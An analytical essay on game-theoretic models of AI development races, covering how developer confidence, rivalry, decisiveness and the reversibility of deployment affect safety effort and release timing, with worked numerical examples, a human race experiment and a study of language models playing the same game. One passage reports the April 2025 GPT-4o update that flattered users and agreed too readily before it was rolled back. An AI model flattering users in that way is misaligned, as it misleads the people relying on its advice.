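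Suppose A's capability is 1. With accurate beliefs, it puts its chance of winning at 0.5 and sets its safety at 0.5. Now suppose it underestimates B's score by 0.4. A raises its safety to 0.7 and puts its chance of winning at 0.7. Its true chance falls to 0.3 because it has slowed down in response to a lead it doesn't have.

A different mistake leaves safety unchanged. Suppose A believes that B's capability can't be above 1.2 but expects B to follow the same rule as before. A's estimate of its chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.83, but the value of a shortcut also rises, because the scores A thinks B could get now fall within a narrower range. P and f rise in the same proportion, so A keeps its safety at 0.5.

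Neither mistake makes A less careful, so in this model optimism about a rival's weakness is a poor explanation for haste. Equally confident developers can still take very different risks in different races. If capabilities ranged only from 0 to 1, a developer at 0.9 would again have a 90% chance of winning, but it would set its safety at 0.45 and run a 55% risk. It would be far more reckless than an equally confident developer in the earlier race because shortcuts matter more in this one.

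### Does giving up safety mean deploying early?

The model uses scores instead of dates, and a higher score means finishing sooner. The confident pair's winner has a score of 0.9 and the doubtful pair's winner has 0.3. The confident winner finishes earlier, as well as more safely, because it was more capable to begin with.

Whether either developer finishes too early depends on the benchmark. With full enmity, the rivals' joint payoff is the chance that the winner's system is safe, so complete safety maximises it. With complete safety, a winner with capability 1.8 would score 0.8 instead of 0.9, and one with capability 0.6 would score −0.4 instead of 0.3. The doubtful winner is therefore 0.7 ahead of the joint-profit benchmark, and the confident one only 0.1. Someone who compared only release dates would wrongly conclude that the confident developer was further ahead of the benchmark, because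 it releases first.

"Safety given up" indicates early deployment only if the skipped safety work, such as testing, would have delayed release. A developer can also give up safety by moving researchers or computing power to other work, and might then release a worse system on the planned date. *Racing to the Precipice* doesn't distinguish between these cases, though confidence might affect them differently. A company sure of its lead could spend generously on safety research throughout the year and still refuse to postpone a launch. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) deals with timing more directly by modeling a race in which a state that waits can learn more about reducing the risks before it uses the technology.

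### A frontrunner and a laggard

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models a choice that is closer to a decision about timing. Each of two states either pauses, which makes its own system completely safe, or races and, if it wins, has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. The table shows what the paper's formulas imply when the winner takes everything and the technology is fairly predictable (an uncertainty of 0.1 in the model's units). The last two columns show how large the loss from a disaster must be, relative to the value of a safe win, before a state pauses.

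| Chance of winning at equal pace | Chance if it alone races | Pauses against a pausing rival if a disaster costs | Pauses against a racing rival if a disaster costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | anything | at least 0.97 |
| 50% | 82% | at least 1.59 | at least 8.9 |
| 10% | 33% | at least 3.66 | at least 16.8 |

If its rival has paused, a state with a 90% chance of winning can raise that chance to 98% by racing. Only 85% of those wins are safe, which leaves about an 83% chance of winning safely. Racing is therefore worse for this favourite even if a disaster does no harm beyond the loss of the prize. An underdog more than triples its chance of winning by racing, so only a very harmful disaster deters it. If the harm from a disaster is set at 2, the favourite pauses and the underdog races, an outcome labelled "Subversion" in the paper.

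The paper assumes that both states know how far apart they are, but its formulas can also show what would happen if both were wrong. Suppose the harm from a disaster equals the value of a safe win, with both set to 1. Two evenly matched states would both race if they knew they were even. Mutual optimism would prevent this race, because if each state wrongly believed it had a 90% chance of winning, it would pause even if it expected the other to race.

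The paper suggests that greater certainty about the technology might encourage a "confident Frontrunner" to race, but its formulas support this only when the lead is small. As uncertainty disappears, a frontrunner pauses if its lead is larger than the boost a laggard gets from racing. If the lead is smaller, the frontrunner races because a racing laggard would otherwise overtake it, which looks more like fear of losing the lead than confidence.

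*Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds a similar pattern in a race that continues over time. Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of that research. In the paper's "pacing equilibrium", the trailing firm always develops at full speed, since this adds no danger until it overtakes the leader. The leader stops once it is far enough ahead of safety research, and waits until either the research or its rival catches up.

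The leader holds back only if the risk is high enough. When the risk is low, both firms race forever, whoever is ahead. When it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so a leader that expects a race may race too, even though it could have waited safely in the pacing equilibrium.

### When confidence does speed up deployment

Good news about a lead can also make a developer hurry if it expects the lead to fade. Suppose A's system has a 20% risk of a ruinous fault, which three months of testing would remove. A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning if it deploys now, but only 50% if it waits, because it expects B to catch up by then. Its chance of winning without a ruinous fault is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% if it deploys now and 50% if it finishes testing, so it deploys now. If weaker test results had led A to put its chance of winning now at 55%, the first figure would have been only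 44%, and A would have finished testing.

In this example, confidence brings deployment forward, as the fourth premise requires. But A would wait if it expected to keep most of its lead and still have a 75% chance in three months. Two developers might both tell their boards that they have an excellent chance of winning, but one has a reason to be careful because it expects to win at its present pace, while the other has a reason to hurry because it expects to win only if it moves now.

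The fixed-share examples from the study of war are an extreme case of a fading lead, because finishing the tests reduces every developer's chance of winning to one half. This could happen in AI if rivals can copy what makes a system better, or if an agreement divides the benefits in advance. The premise holds in those settings, but probably not in a market where the better system wins no matter when it is released.

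*Racing to Ruin* describes another kind of optimism that keeps developers advancing, the belief that a rival is about to stop. Two firms improve their technology until they decide to stop for good, and each advance raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Suppose their profits are equal shares of a fixed market, and a firm that advances alone at first increases its share at a rate of 50% per unit of time. If both advance, their shares stay at one half and only the risk grows. But a firm that believed its rival was about to stop would expect to pull ahead and keep going until the disaster rate reached 0.5 per unit of time.

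*Racing to Ruin* proves that, when the firms see each other's decisions immediately, the more advanced firm never goes beyond the point where an overoptimistic firm, one that expects to leave its rival behind, would stop. The firms in the model don't hold this belief, which the proof uses only to find the limit. But the calculation shows how such a belief can make a dangerous advance look worthwhile. The effect weakens once a firm is far ahead. A firm with 90% of the market would gain from further progress at a rate of only 0.1, and would stop at a much lower risk.

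Spending on speed could respond to confidence in the same way. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between safety and speed, which raises their chance of being first. A firm would have a reason to move resources away from safety if its private results suggested that a little more speed would secure the lead, but less reason if it already felt secure. The paper emphasises a different reason for racing, which does not require confidence.

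### Fear of falling behind

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size below which firms expect to benefit from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human-level ability across many tasks. In larger markets, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

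Suppose that whichever firm builds AGI has an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 50. A firm then expects 8 − 10 = −2 if it builds AGI first and −10 if a rival does. Each firm would prefer that nobody built it, but if somebody will, each would rather be first. The comparison is the same whether a firm expects to win or lose.

The effect of adding competitors is also evidence against confidence as the main cause, at least in this model. When more firms compete, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, even though its chance of winning would normally fall. *Racing to the Precipice* gives a similar result at the settings used above, where average risk rises from one third with two teams to two thirds with five. But in that model, extra teams lower the risk when capability matters far more than shortcuts, because a low-capability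 team is then less likely to win.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) also finds that extra players make the others less reckless, in a model where too much unsafe activity threatens everyone's survival. All players in the model choose the same level of activity, even if they value winning differently, and whether a given level can be an equilibrium depends only on the most reckless player. One especially eager developer could therefore make the others hurry too, so the others' haste would be weak evidence of their own hopes of winning.

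*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models an extreme case of the fear of being second, in which players deploy as if there were no risk of catastrophe, however large the catastrophe would be. Suppose A expects B to deploy next week, with a 10% chance of a disaster in which each would lose 1,000. If A deploys this week with the same 10% risk, its expected loss is still 100, but it also gets the prize. The size of the disaster therefore doesn't affect A's choice.

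The size of the disaster cancels out only if the risk is the same whoever deploys. If A could make its own system safer by waiting and still have a good chance of winning, the size would matter again, as it does for the frontrunner and the laggard. A confident developer is more likely to be in that position, so its confidence weakens the pressure to act first.

How a developer responds to learning that its lead is larger than it thought should therefore depend on why it was hurrying. It should delay if it was hurrying out of fear, but move even sooner if it was hurrying because it expected to win by moving now.

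### People in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Domingos and Han, gives some evidence on how people respond to their position in a race. Pairs of online participants played as companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half, and Unsafe also paid 1.4 more in that round. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

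The company further ahead at the end won 100, and tied companies won 50 each. A winner then risked losing everything it had earned, while a loser faced no such risk. The probability of this loss was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. In a nine-round race with the 90% maximum, for example, each Unsafe choice would add ten percentage points to the winner's risk. A likely winner therefore had the same reason for care as in *Racing to the Precipice*.

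The researchers preregistered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's attitudes to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. Behaviour at the 10% level, which they added later, differed modestly from behaviour at the other two levels, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. One caption describes more Unsafe play at the higher risks, while the regression coefficients and the discussion indicate less.

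The findings about position come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. When a player's own last move was Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had played Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). When both had just played Safe, those odds were about a quarter lower for each step of the player's lead (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048).

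The effect of being ahead is fragile:

- Without a control for the player's first move, its coefficient is −0.238 (p = 0.113).
- After a player's own Unsafe move and a Safe move by the rival, it reverses to about +0.17, so a larger lead goes with more Unsafe play.
- In a simpler regression that gives a lead the same effect in every situation, the coefficient is slightly positive.
- In the type of regression that the researchers had registered in advance, neither the lead (p = 0.064) nor the rival's last move (p = 0.057) quite reaches the usual 5% threshold.

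Winners also played Unsafe more often than losers on average, but this follows from the rules. Both players complete the same number of rounds, so the player who finishes ahead always chose Unsafe more often. The result therefore doesn't contradict the idea that likely winners take more care.

The same is true during the race. Nobody had a head start, so a player could get ahead only by taking more risks than the rival. Players who were ahead were therefore likely to be those more willing to choose Unsafe in general, which could hide any tendency of a lead to make them more careful. The experiment had no equivalent of the leader in *Racing to the Precipice*, who starts with a more capable system and can win while taking more precautions.

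Domingos and Han interpret the results as fear of falling behind, but caution that their regressions show associations, since each choice depends on everything both players did earlier. The results would also fit players simply copying their rival's last move, and the analysis doesn't measure what players feared or how likely they thought they were to win. An experiment to test the fourth premise would need to give randomly chosen players a head start and ask all players for their chances of winning before each move. It could also vary how quickly a lead fades, which should determine whether confident players slow down or speed up.

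### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play this two-company game and versions with three to five companies. The models did not share a strategy. Some played Unsafe at similar overall rates but responded differently to a rival's moves and to being ahead or behind, so the overall rates don't show the behaviour that matters for the fourth premise.

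In the larger races, the relationship between a company's rank and its Unsafe play depended on which model was playing. It also depended on how the prompt described the company's executive, for example as someone who believes that rival firms do better through mutual restraint. Adding companies did not steadily raise or lower the rate of Unsafe play.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether the models understood the game. Models that recalled the rules well could still make errors in tracking the race and calculating expected payoffs. Under the same rules, giving models correct arithmetic or changing the required answer format could change their later choices. A model that plays Safe while in the lead may therefore not have calculated that it is ahead.

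## Deployments that can be withdrawn and deployments that cannot

A developer deciding whether to release a system now or test it for longer also has to consider how it could respond if the release went wrong. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. Three days later, OpenAI began restoring the previous version. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that others need to run the model, can't withdraw it this way because it can't delete the copies on other people's computers.

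### Access, harm and restraint

Access is reversible if the developer can stop people from using the system. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o because the model ran on computers OpenAI controlled. But users can make access hard to reverse even when the developer is able to shut the system off. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) suggest that once secondary schools use language models, it may be impossible to reverse this, even if it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

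Harm is reversible if withdrawing the system ends the damage. Restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o stopped the flattery but couldn't undo decisions people had already made on bad advice. If a system helps someone steal medical records, switching it off doesn't get the records back. Harm can also fade while people still have access to the system. Published weights that help attackers find software flaws stay in circulation but become less dangerous as software makers fix those flaws.

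Restraint is reversible if a developer that holds back can still go ahead later. A company that postpones a launch can usually launch a month later, unless a rival has taken the market by then. Restarting a research programme after its staff have left may be much harder.

Knowledge is hard to withdraw too. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) treats research as irreversible because people who have learnt to build bombs will always know how to. In the paper's model, developers who are more optimistic that the technology will be beneficial want to take it further, but this is not optimism about beating a rival.

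### What a developer learns by deploying

Choi and colleagues assume that access and harm are both reversible. Their full model adds a second period to the one-period case, in which a safe system earned 1 and an unsafe one cost L. The developer can deploy in either period or never, and it withdraws an unsafe system after one period. If λ is again the risk that the system is unsafe and δ is the weight on second-period payoffs, deploying at once is worth

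(1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL.

A developer that waits spends the first period on a test that detects an unsafe system with probability β. It then deploys unless the test has found a fault, which is worth

δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L].

Suppose L = 4, β = 0.8, the two periods count equally and the risk is 15%. Of 100 such systems, 15 are unsafe, and the test finds 12 of them.

| | Deploy at once, can withdraw | Deploy at once, cannot withdraw | Test first |
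|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings from the 85 safe systems | 170 | 170 | 85 |
| Cost of the unsafe systems deployed | 60 | 120 | 12 |
| Average payoff per system | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

A developer should deploy at once if it can withdraw its system and test first if it can't. The difference of 0.60 between the first two columns is the information value of deployment. Deploying reveals whether the system is safe, so a developer that can withdraw an unsafe system avoids a second period of liability. Choi and colleagues observe that this value falls to zero if withdrawal is impossible. They don't work out that case, so the middle column is a separate calculation using their formulas.

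The same calculation gives the highest risk at which the developer should deploy at once:

- with withdrawal, 1 / (1 + [1 − δ(1 − β)]L), or about 23.8%;
- without withdrawal, 1 / (1 + (1 + δβ)L), or about 12.2%.

With only one period and no test, the threshold would be 20%. The ability to withdraw makes a developer willing to lose money at first to learn. Without that ability, the developer should sometimes wait even when deploying at once would be profitable. Two developers that both put the risk at 15% could therefore be right to make opposite choices if only one can withdraw its system. The fifth premise, that deployment happens before the benchmark date, depends on reversibility because a developer that can withdraw its system may do best to deploy today.

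Reversibility also affects how good a test has to be to be worth running. In the example, a developer that can withdraw its system never tests first if the test finds fewer than half of unsafe systems. Instead, it deploys at once if the risk is below one third and otherwise never deploys. If deployment is permanent, even a weak test is worth using at some levels of risk.

Most real withdrawals would prevent only part of the later harm. In the 15% case, deploying at once is better than testing if withdrawal would prevent more than about 38% of the second-period damage. A developer that expects withdrawal to prevent 60% of that damage, when it would actually prevent 20%, would deploy too soon because of that error, whether or not it expected to beat a rival.

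Misjudging the risk also does much more damage when deployment is permanent. Suppose the true risk is 30%, but a misleadingly good test result leads the developer to estimate it at 10%. The developer then deploys at once, whether or not it can withdraw later. Testing first would have been worth 0.46 on average, while deploying at once is worth 0.20 if the developer can withdraw and −1.00 if it can't.

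### Adding a rival

At a risk of 15%, the developers in this example would deploy immediately even if one owner ran both. Rivalry makes a difference only when the risk is above 20%, where deploying in the first period loses money on average.

Choi and colleagues give two identical firms the same choice. If both release together, they split the market equally. If one releases first and its system proves safe, it keeps a share k of more than half the market when the other enters. The firms' risks may be correlated. At a correlation of zero, one system's safety carries no information about the other's, and at a correlation of one, both systems are safe or neither is.

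The table gives A's expected payoff over the two periods if the risk is 22%, the correlation is 0.5 and the test is perfect. A safe firm with the whole market earns 100 in a period, and an unsafe one loses 400.

| First mover's share | Both wait | Only A deploys | Both deploy | Only B deploys | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 43.3 | 36.8 | 38.3 | 39.8 | Both wait |
| 60% | 43.3 | 40.2 | 38.3 | 36.3 | Both wait or both deploy |
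| 70% | 43.3 | 47.2 | 38.3 | 29.4 | Both deploy |

When the first mover keeps 70%, each firm does better by deploying immediately, whatever the other does. Each ends up with 38.3, but would have had 43.3 if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

When the first mover keeps 60%, A prefers to wait if B waits and to deploy if B deploys. There are then two equilibria, one where both firms wait and one where both deploy, and both firms are better off in the first. Choi and colleagues attribute the second to fear of missing out. A firm that expects its rival to deploy has more reason to deploy too, partly because the two then share the first-period loss. In this example, both equilibria exist when the first mover's share is between about 57% and 64%.

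More similar systems make a race more likely. A first mover's larger share has value only if both systems are safe, since otherwise the two firms don't compete for customers. Both systems are more often safe when their risks are correlated. If the first mover keeps 64% of customers, there are two equilibria when the risks are independent, but deploying immediately is the only equilibrium when the risks are identical.

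Similarity can also have the opposite effect if the firms' own tests are unreliable. Suppose the systems share all their faults, the test finds 80% of unsafe systems, the risk is 27% and the first mover keeps 60%. If B deploys, A can wait and learn for certain from the outcome whether its own system is safe. A then gets 29.2 by waiting, compared with 19.0 by deploying too. If B waits, A gets 17.1 by waiting and 8.8 by deploying. Both firms therefore wait, each hoping that the other will deploy first. Their combined profit is 34.1, compared with 38.0 if either had deployed.

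A higher risk can therefore turn a race into a stand-off. Choi and colleagues find this when liability equals one period's profit and the firms avoid races driven only by fear of missing out. If the first mover keeps 75%, there can be a race to the bottom when the risk is between 50% and 60%, and too little early deployment when it is between 60% and about 73%. Above that, no firm deploys in the first period, which is the right outcome.

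The paper solves the two-firm game only for systems that firms can withdraw. A simple extension assumes that an unsafe system loses its customers after the first period but keeps causing damage, which costs its developer the same amount again. In the 70% row of the table, A's payoff from deploying alone then falls from 47.2 to −40.8, and its payoff when both deploy falls from 38.3 to −5.7. Waiting becomes better for A whatever B does, so the race disappears. Permanence discourages early deployment here because the developer bears the cost of the continuing damage.

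Choi and colleagues recommend public support for open-weight models, which would make it harder for a first mover to hold on to its market. But a developer can't recall open weights, and much of the harm from them might fall on people who could never make the developer pay. The policy would reduce the reward for deploying first, but it would also give up the ability to withdraw a deployment, which the rest of the paper's model assumes.

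### What optimism would add to this race

The two firms hold the same beliefs when they first choose, and get private test results only if they wait. The model's races therefore involve no mutual optimism. Different ways of adding private optimism to the model have different effects.

Suppose the first mover keeps 60% of the market, and each firm overestimates its share by 25 percentage points whenever the two share a market. Each firm then expects 85% if it deploys first, 65% if it deploys second and 75% if they deploy together, so their estimates for a joint deployment add up to 150%. Each firm now prefers to wait whatever the other does, so this overconfidence removes the equilibrium in which both deploy. A strong product raises a firm's expected sales in the second period by the same amount whenever the firm enters. In the first period, it only gives the firm a larger share of a market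 that loses money on average. The effect is small, since waiting beats deploying by only 0.6 if the rival deploys, but it is the opposite of what the fourth premise predicts.

Optimism about the reward for going first does speed up deployment. If each firm believes that a first mover would keep 70% instead of 60%, both deploy at once. But these beliefs don't contradict each other, because both firms could be right about how much an early start is worth.

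Good private news about safety has the strongest effect. A firm that estimates its own risk at below 20% deploys at once, whatever its rival does, and again both firms could be right in their estimates.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Delay is useful only if the developer learns something in the meantime. In Choi and colleagues' model, it can learn from testing or from use. Two studies of how fast society should adopt AI each focus on one way of learning. Both analyze what a planner should do for society as a whole, so neither includes optimism about beating a rival.

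In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn with time, however little they use the technology. A harmful technology eventually reveals itself through a disaster, so each year without one is good news. When a disaster happens, each sector of the economy that has adopted the technology may find that it can't switch back. A sector should adopt once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck, which is

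chance that the technology is harmful × rate at which disasters arrive if it is × chance of getting stuck × lasting loss if stuck.

Suppose the new technology produces 20% more than the old one and improves by 2% a year instead of 1%. It has an even chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, a disaster arrives at a rate of 10% a year, after which the damage is one and a half times the technology's output. With a discount rate of 5%, a sector with a 5% chance of getting stuck with the technology should adopt it at once. A sector with a 50% chance should wait about 16 years. If there has been no disaster by then, the chance that the technology is harmful has fallen to about 17%.

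Acemoglu and Lensman also find that adoption should eventually be slower if the technology improves faster. Its power to do damage grows with its usefulness, so getting stuck with it becomes more harmful. Private firms adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that harm comes to light only through use. There are two periods, and if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it. Waiting then teaches nothing. Let b be the benefit of full adoption in each period, d the damage if AI is harmful, and μ the chance that it is. If adoption is reversible, society should adopt fully at once when

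μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb),

after correcting a sign in the printed formula. Otherwise it shouldn't adopt at all. The table shows the best level of first-period adoption when b = 1, d = 4 and the periods count equally.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 67% |
| 28% | 100% | 43% |
| 35% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% |

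At any risk above 25%, adoption does more harm than good on average in a single period. A planner who can reverse adoption should still adopt fully when the risk is 28% or 35%, because learning whether the technology is harmful is worth the temporary loss. If adoption is permanent, the planner should adopt partially at 28%, which gives a fair chance of discovering any harm while limiting how much of the economy is stuck with it.

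Real AI systems have faults that appear only in use and faults that developers can look for before release. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update after its usual tests, and its flattery became obvious only in use, which is how Gans's model assumes developers learn about faults. A laboratory can check in advance whether users can extract instructions for a dangerous weapon, and missing such a fault could cause permanent harm, so the case for waiting is much stronger there. A limited release makes sense when a developer can learn only from use but can't fully undo the harm.

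### When a rival takes away the option to wait

Economists call the right to postpone an irreversible decision a real option. In the single-developer example, permanent deployment was worth 0.50 at once and 0.73 after testing, so the option to wait was worth 0.23. A rival can eliminate that value. If A can secure the whole market by deploying now but might lose all of it by testing first, then testing first is better only if A's chance of still winning afterwards is more than 0.50/0.73, or about 68%.

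Mutual overconfidence would preserve the option here. Two developers that each put this chance at 80% would both finish testing, even though their estimates add up to 160%. If both correctly put it at 50%, both would deploy at once.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a race in which the option is worth nothing. Suppose the prize is V, deployment costs I, the system is safe with probability π, and a disaster costs each side D, whoever caused it. If the winner takes everything, the leader gets

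πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower gets −(1 − π)D. The expected cost of a disaster cancels out, so leading is better than following whenever πV is greater than I. The table shows how large the prize must be when I = 10 and π = 0.8.

| Cost of a disaster to each side | Leading beats following | Leader expects a gain | Both sides together expect a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
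| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

If the prize is worth 30 and a disaster means a loss of 100, each side would rather lead than follow, even though the leader expects a net loss. If the disaster is ten times worse, this happens over a wider range of prizes.

In the extension of Choi and colleagues' model, lasting harm stopped the race because it fell only on the firm that deployed, but here it falls equally on both sides. The paper's remedies follow from this difference. If each side loses 100 in a disaster, making only the leader liable for an additional 200 would raise the first threshold to 62.5, the point where deployment starts to benefit the two sides taken together. Guaranteeing the follower 40% of the prize would have the same effect.

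These thresholds assume that the rival is about to deploy, and they compare leading with following at the moment of deployment. They don't measure what both sides would gain by waiting another year, which the paper leaves to future research. The paper therefore shows that an imminent rival can make waiting worthless, but not how close to deployment the rival has to be. It also describes a 2002 model by Weeds in which two firms in a winner-take-all patent race may both hold back at first if the uncertainty is large enough.

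The basic model gives both sides the same beliefs, but an extension lets each developer believe that its own system is safer than its rival's, which is the closest these papers come to private optimism. If A thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and B's has a 70% chance, A will believe that deploying first lowers the risk for everyone. When the loss from a disaster is 50, this belief halves the smallest prize for which A would deploy, from 12.5 to 6.25. When the loss is 100, A would deploy even for no prize.

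B may hold the same belief about A. Both systems can be safe, but they can't each be safer than the other, so these beliefs contradict each other in the same way as rival estimates of winning, and they do bring deployment forward. The effect is stronger the more each developer fears a disaster. The paper takes the beliefs as fixed. If A instead treated B's readiness to deploy as evidence that B's tests had gone well, A would see a smaller gap between the two systems and have less reason to hurry.

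### When stopping cannot be undone

In *Racing to Ruin*, restraint is the permanent choice because a firm that stops advancing can't resume. Danger in the model comes from development, not use, so a firm that has stopped can keep selling what it has built without adding to the danger, and there is no further risk once both firms have stopped.

Because deployments in this race can't be withdrawn, there is a point beyond which advancing alone isn't worth the risk. If one firm stops there and the other sees it, the other will stop too, and both firms can work this out in advance.

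In one of the paper's examples, the disaster rate starts at 0.2 per unit of time and grows at a rate of 40%. With a moderate reward for being ahead, the limit is about 3.5 units of time, when the disaster rate is 0.8. A firm whose rival had never started would stop at about 1.9, when the rate is 0.43. In every equilibrium, the more advanced firm stops between these two times. This result depends on stopping being permanent, because a firm that could resume could also threaten to do so.

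It also depends on the danger ending when development ends. If the technology already built could still cause a disaster, a firm that stops avoids only the additional risk of going further. In the same example, the paper's rule for that case gives no limit, because the extra danger from each further step never outweighs the extra profit. A higher but constant level of danger would make matters worse, since the firms would have less future profit to protect.

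A permanent stop is also risky if the rival might never follow. In another example, a firm's future is worth 10 times its current profit if both firms stop now, 1.18 times if both race forever, and 0.74 times if it stops alone and the rival never does. A firm takes two units of time, on average, to learn that its rival has stopped. Each firm is either rational or committed to racing whatever happens. If each thinks the chance that its rival is rational is below about 9%, both race forever in every equilibrium. Between 9% and 17%, they may either race forever or stop at once. Above 17%, the highest possible chance that two rational firms race forever falls as they become more confident that their rival is rational. In this example, the firms race because they distrust each other, and they needn't expect to win.

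No firm in *Racing to Ruin* has private information about its own strength or safety. If both firms wrongly believed that the other was about to stop, each would continue to the limit of 3.5 and then stop. This kind of mutual optimism could lengthen a race, but it couldn't push the firms past the limit.

Optimism about safety could have the kind of effect the third premise requires, where a second optimist extends the race beyond what one would do alone. Suppose a firm's tests lead it to estimate the disaster rate at half its true level. If its rival stopped at 3.5, the mistaken firm would continue alone to about 4.4. If both firms made the same mistake, each would have more to lose by letting the other pull ahead, and the limit would move to 5.2, where the true disaster rate is 1.6. But the two firms would agree about the danger, and neither would have to overrate its chance of winning.

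## Would sharing evaluation results delay deployment?

If conflicting private estimates cause early deployment, publishing the test results those estimates are based on should delay it. Rivals with a common prior who see the same results will agree on who is likely to win, so their estimates of their own chances will again add up to 1. Fey and Ramsay's two examples provide a quick check of this prediction.

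In the example with breakthrough, copycat and ordinary results, five of the nine possible pairs raced when each developer saw only its own result. Showing B both results raised this to seven. If A sees both as well, four pairs still race. Two developers with breakthroughs no longer race, because each learns that the odds are even. But a copycat that learns its rival has a breakthrough expects 65 from racing and 50 from restraint, so it deploys. Publishing the results therefore prevents only one of the three races between optimists.

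In the example with sound and weak results, nobody was optimistic, and the chance of a race was either zero or 8/9, depending on what the developers expected of each other. If both results are public, a developer with a sound result deploys when the other's is weak, which happens 4/9 of the time. Publishing would therefore halve the chance of a race in an industry that expects one, but raise it from zero to 4/9 in an industry that doesn't.

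The remaining races begin because one side learns that it is stronger and no longer wants an even split. If holding back instead gave each side a share equal to its published chance of winning, racing would only cost them money. Governments might negotiate such terms, but companies choosing release dates usually can't.

### Rivals who learn how close they are

A developer that keeps testing usually stays in the race, so published results may also change how much care it takes. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the model from *Racing to the Precipice* to study this. Each of two states again has a capability x between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s, which gives it a performance of k = x − s. In the earlier model, the better performer always won. Here, state 1 wins with probability

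exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)],

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, the race is a coin toss. A performance lead of 0.2 wins about 65% of the time at m = 3 and 88% of the time at m = 10.

The payoffs are the same as before. State 1's expected payoff is P₁s₁ + (1 − e)P₂s₂, where P₁ and P₂ are the two states' chances of winning and e is the enmity between them.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three conditions as the earlier model: capabilities are public, private, or unknown even to their owners. The table shows what the model's equations imply for public capabilities and full enmity (e = 1).

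| Lead in capability | Safety of leader and laggard, m = 3 | Risk of disaster, m = 3 | Safety of leader and laggard, m = 10 | Risk of disaster, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 33% | 0.20 and 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.74 and 0.61 | 32% | 0.29 and 0.15 | 76% |
| 1 | 1.00 and 0.43 | 12% | 0.90 and 0.11 | 18% |

Publishing capabilities can therefore either ease or intensify the race, depending on how close the states are. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the leader can be careful without much risk of losing and the laggard gains little from shortcuts. But when states learn they are close, they cut safety sharply, since a small shortcut could decide the race.

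Suppose the race is perfectly decisive, capabilities range from 0 to 2, and enmity is full. The winner's safety is half its capability if results are private, and equals its lead in capability, up to a maximum of 1, if they are public. Publishing therefore raises the risk whenever the weaker developer has more than half the capability of the stronger one. This happens in half of all pairs, including every mutually optimistic pair, because both developers in such a pair have capabilities above 1.41.

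For the earlier pair of developers, with capabilities of 1.8 and 1.6, publishing evaluation results ends the disagreement but raises the risk of disaster from 10% to 80%. If mutual optimism caused early deployment in this race, publishing should have lowered that risk. Publishing does lower the risk, from 40% to zero, for developers with capabilities of 1.2 and 0.2, but they were not mutually optimistic to begin with, since they put their chances of winning at only 60% and 10%.

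The result changes when luck matters more. In a simulation with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public capabilities are riskier than private ones only when m, which is higher when luck matters less, is above about 6. When m is 6, a competitor with a performance lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time.

The reason is that sharing results changes how much a state gains by cutting safety. If two states know they are level, a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning at a rate of m/4, where m is how decisive the race is. Each state then chooses a safety level of 2/(em), up to a maximum of 1, so safety falls towards zero as the race becomes more decisive and recovers quickly as it becomes less so. If capabilities are private, a state's rival could be well ahead or well behind, so cutting safety often makes no difference to who wins, even in a very decisive race. Safety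 therefore depends much less on m.

The unknown condition is always at least as safe as the private one. Developers can't return to the unknown condition by sharing results, but the comparison suggests that testing can make the race riskier when a developer learns about its own capability and nothing about its rival's.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in new fields and high when a technology builds on an existing one. Developers that improve each model by adding data and computing power to a familiar design seem closer to the second case. But a small technical lead may not win many customers, so a race to top a benchmark could be much more decisive than a race for customers.

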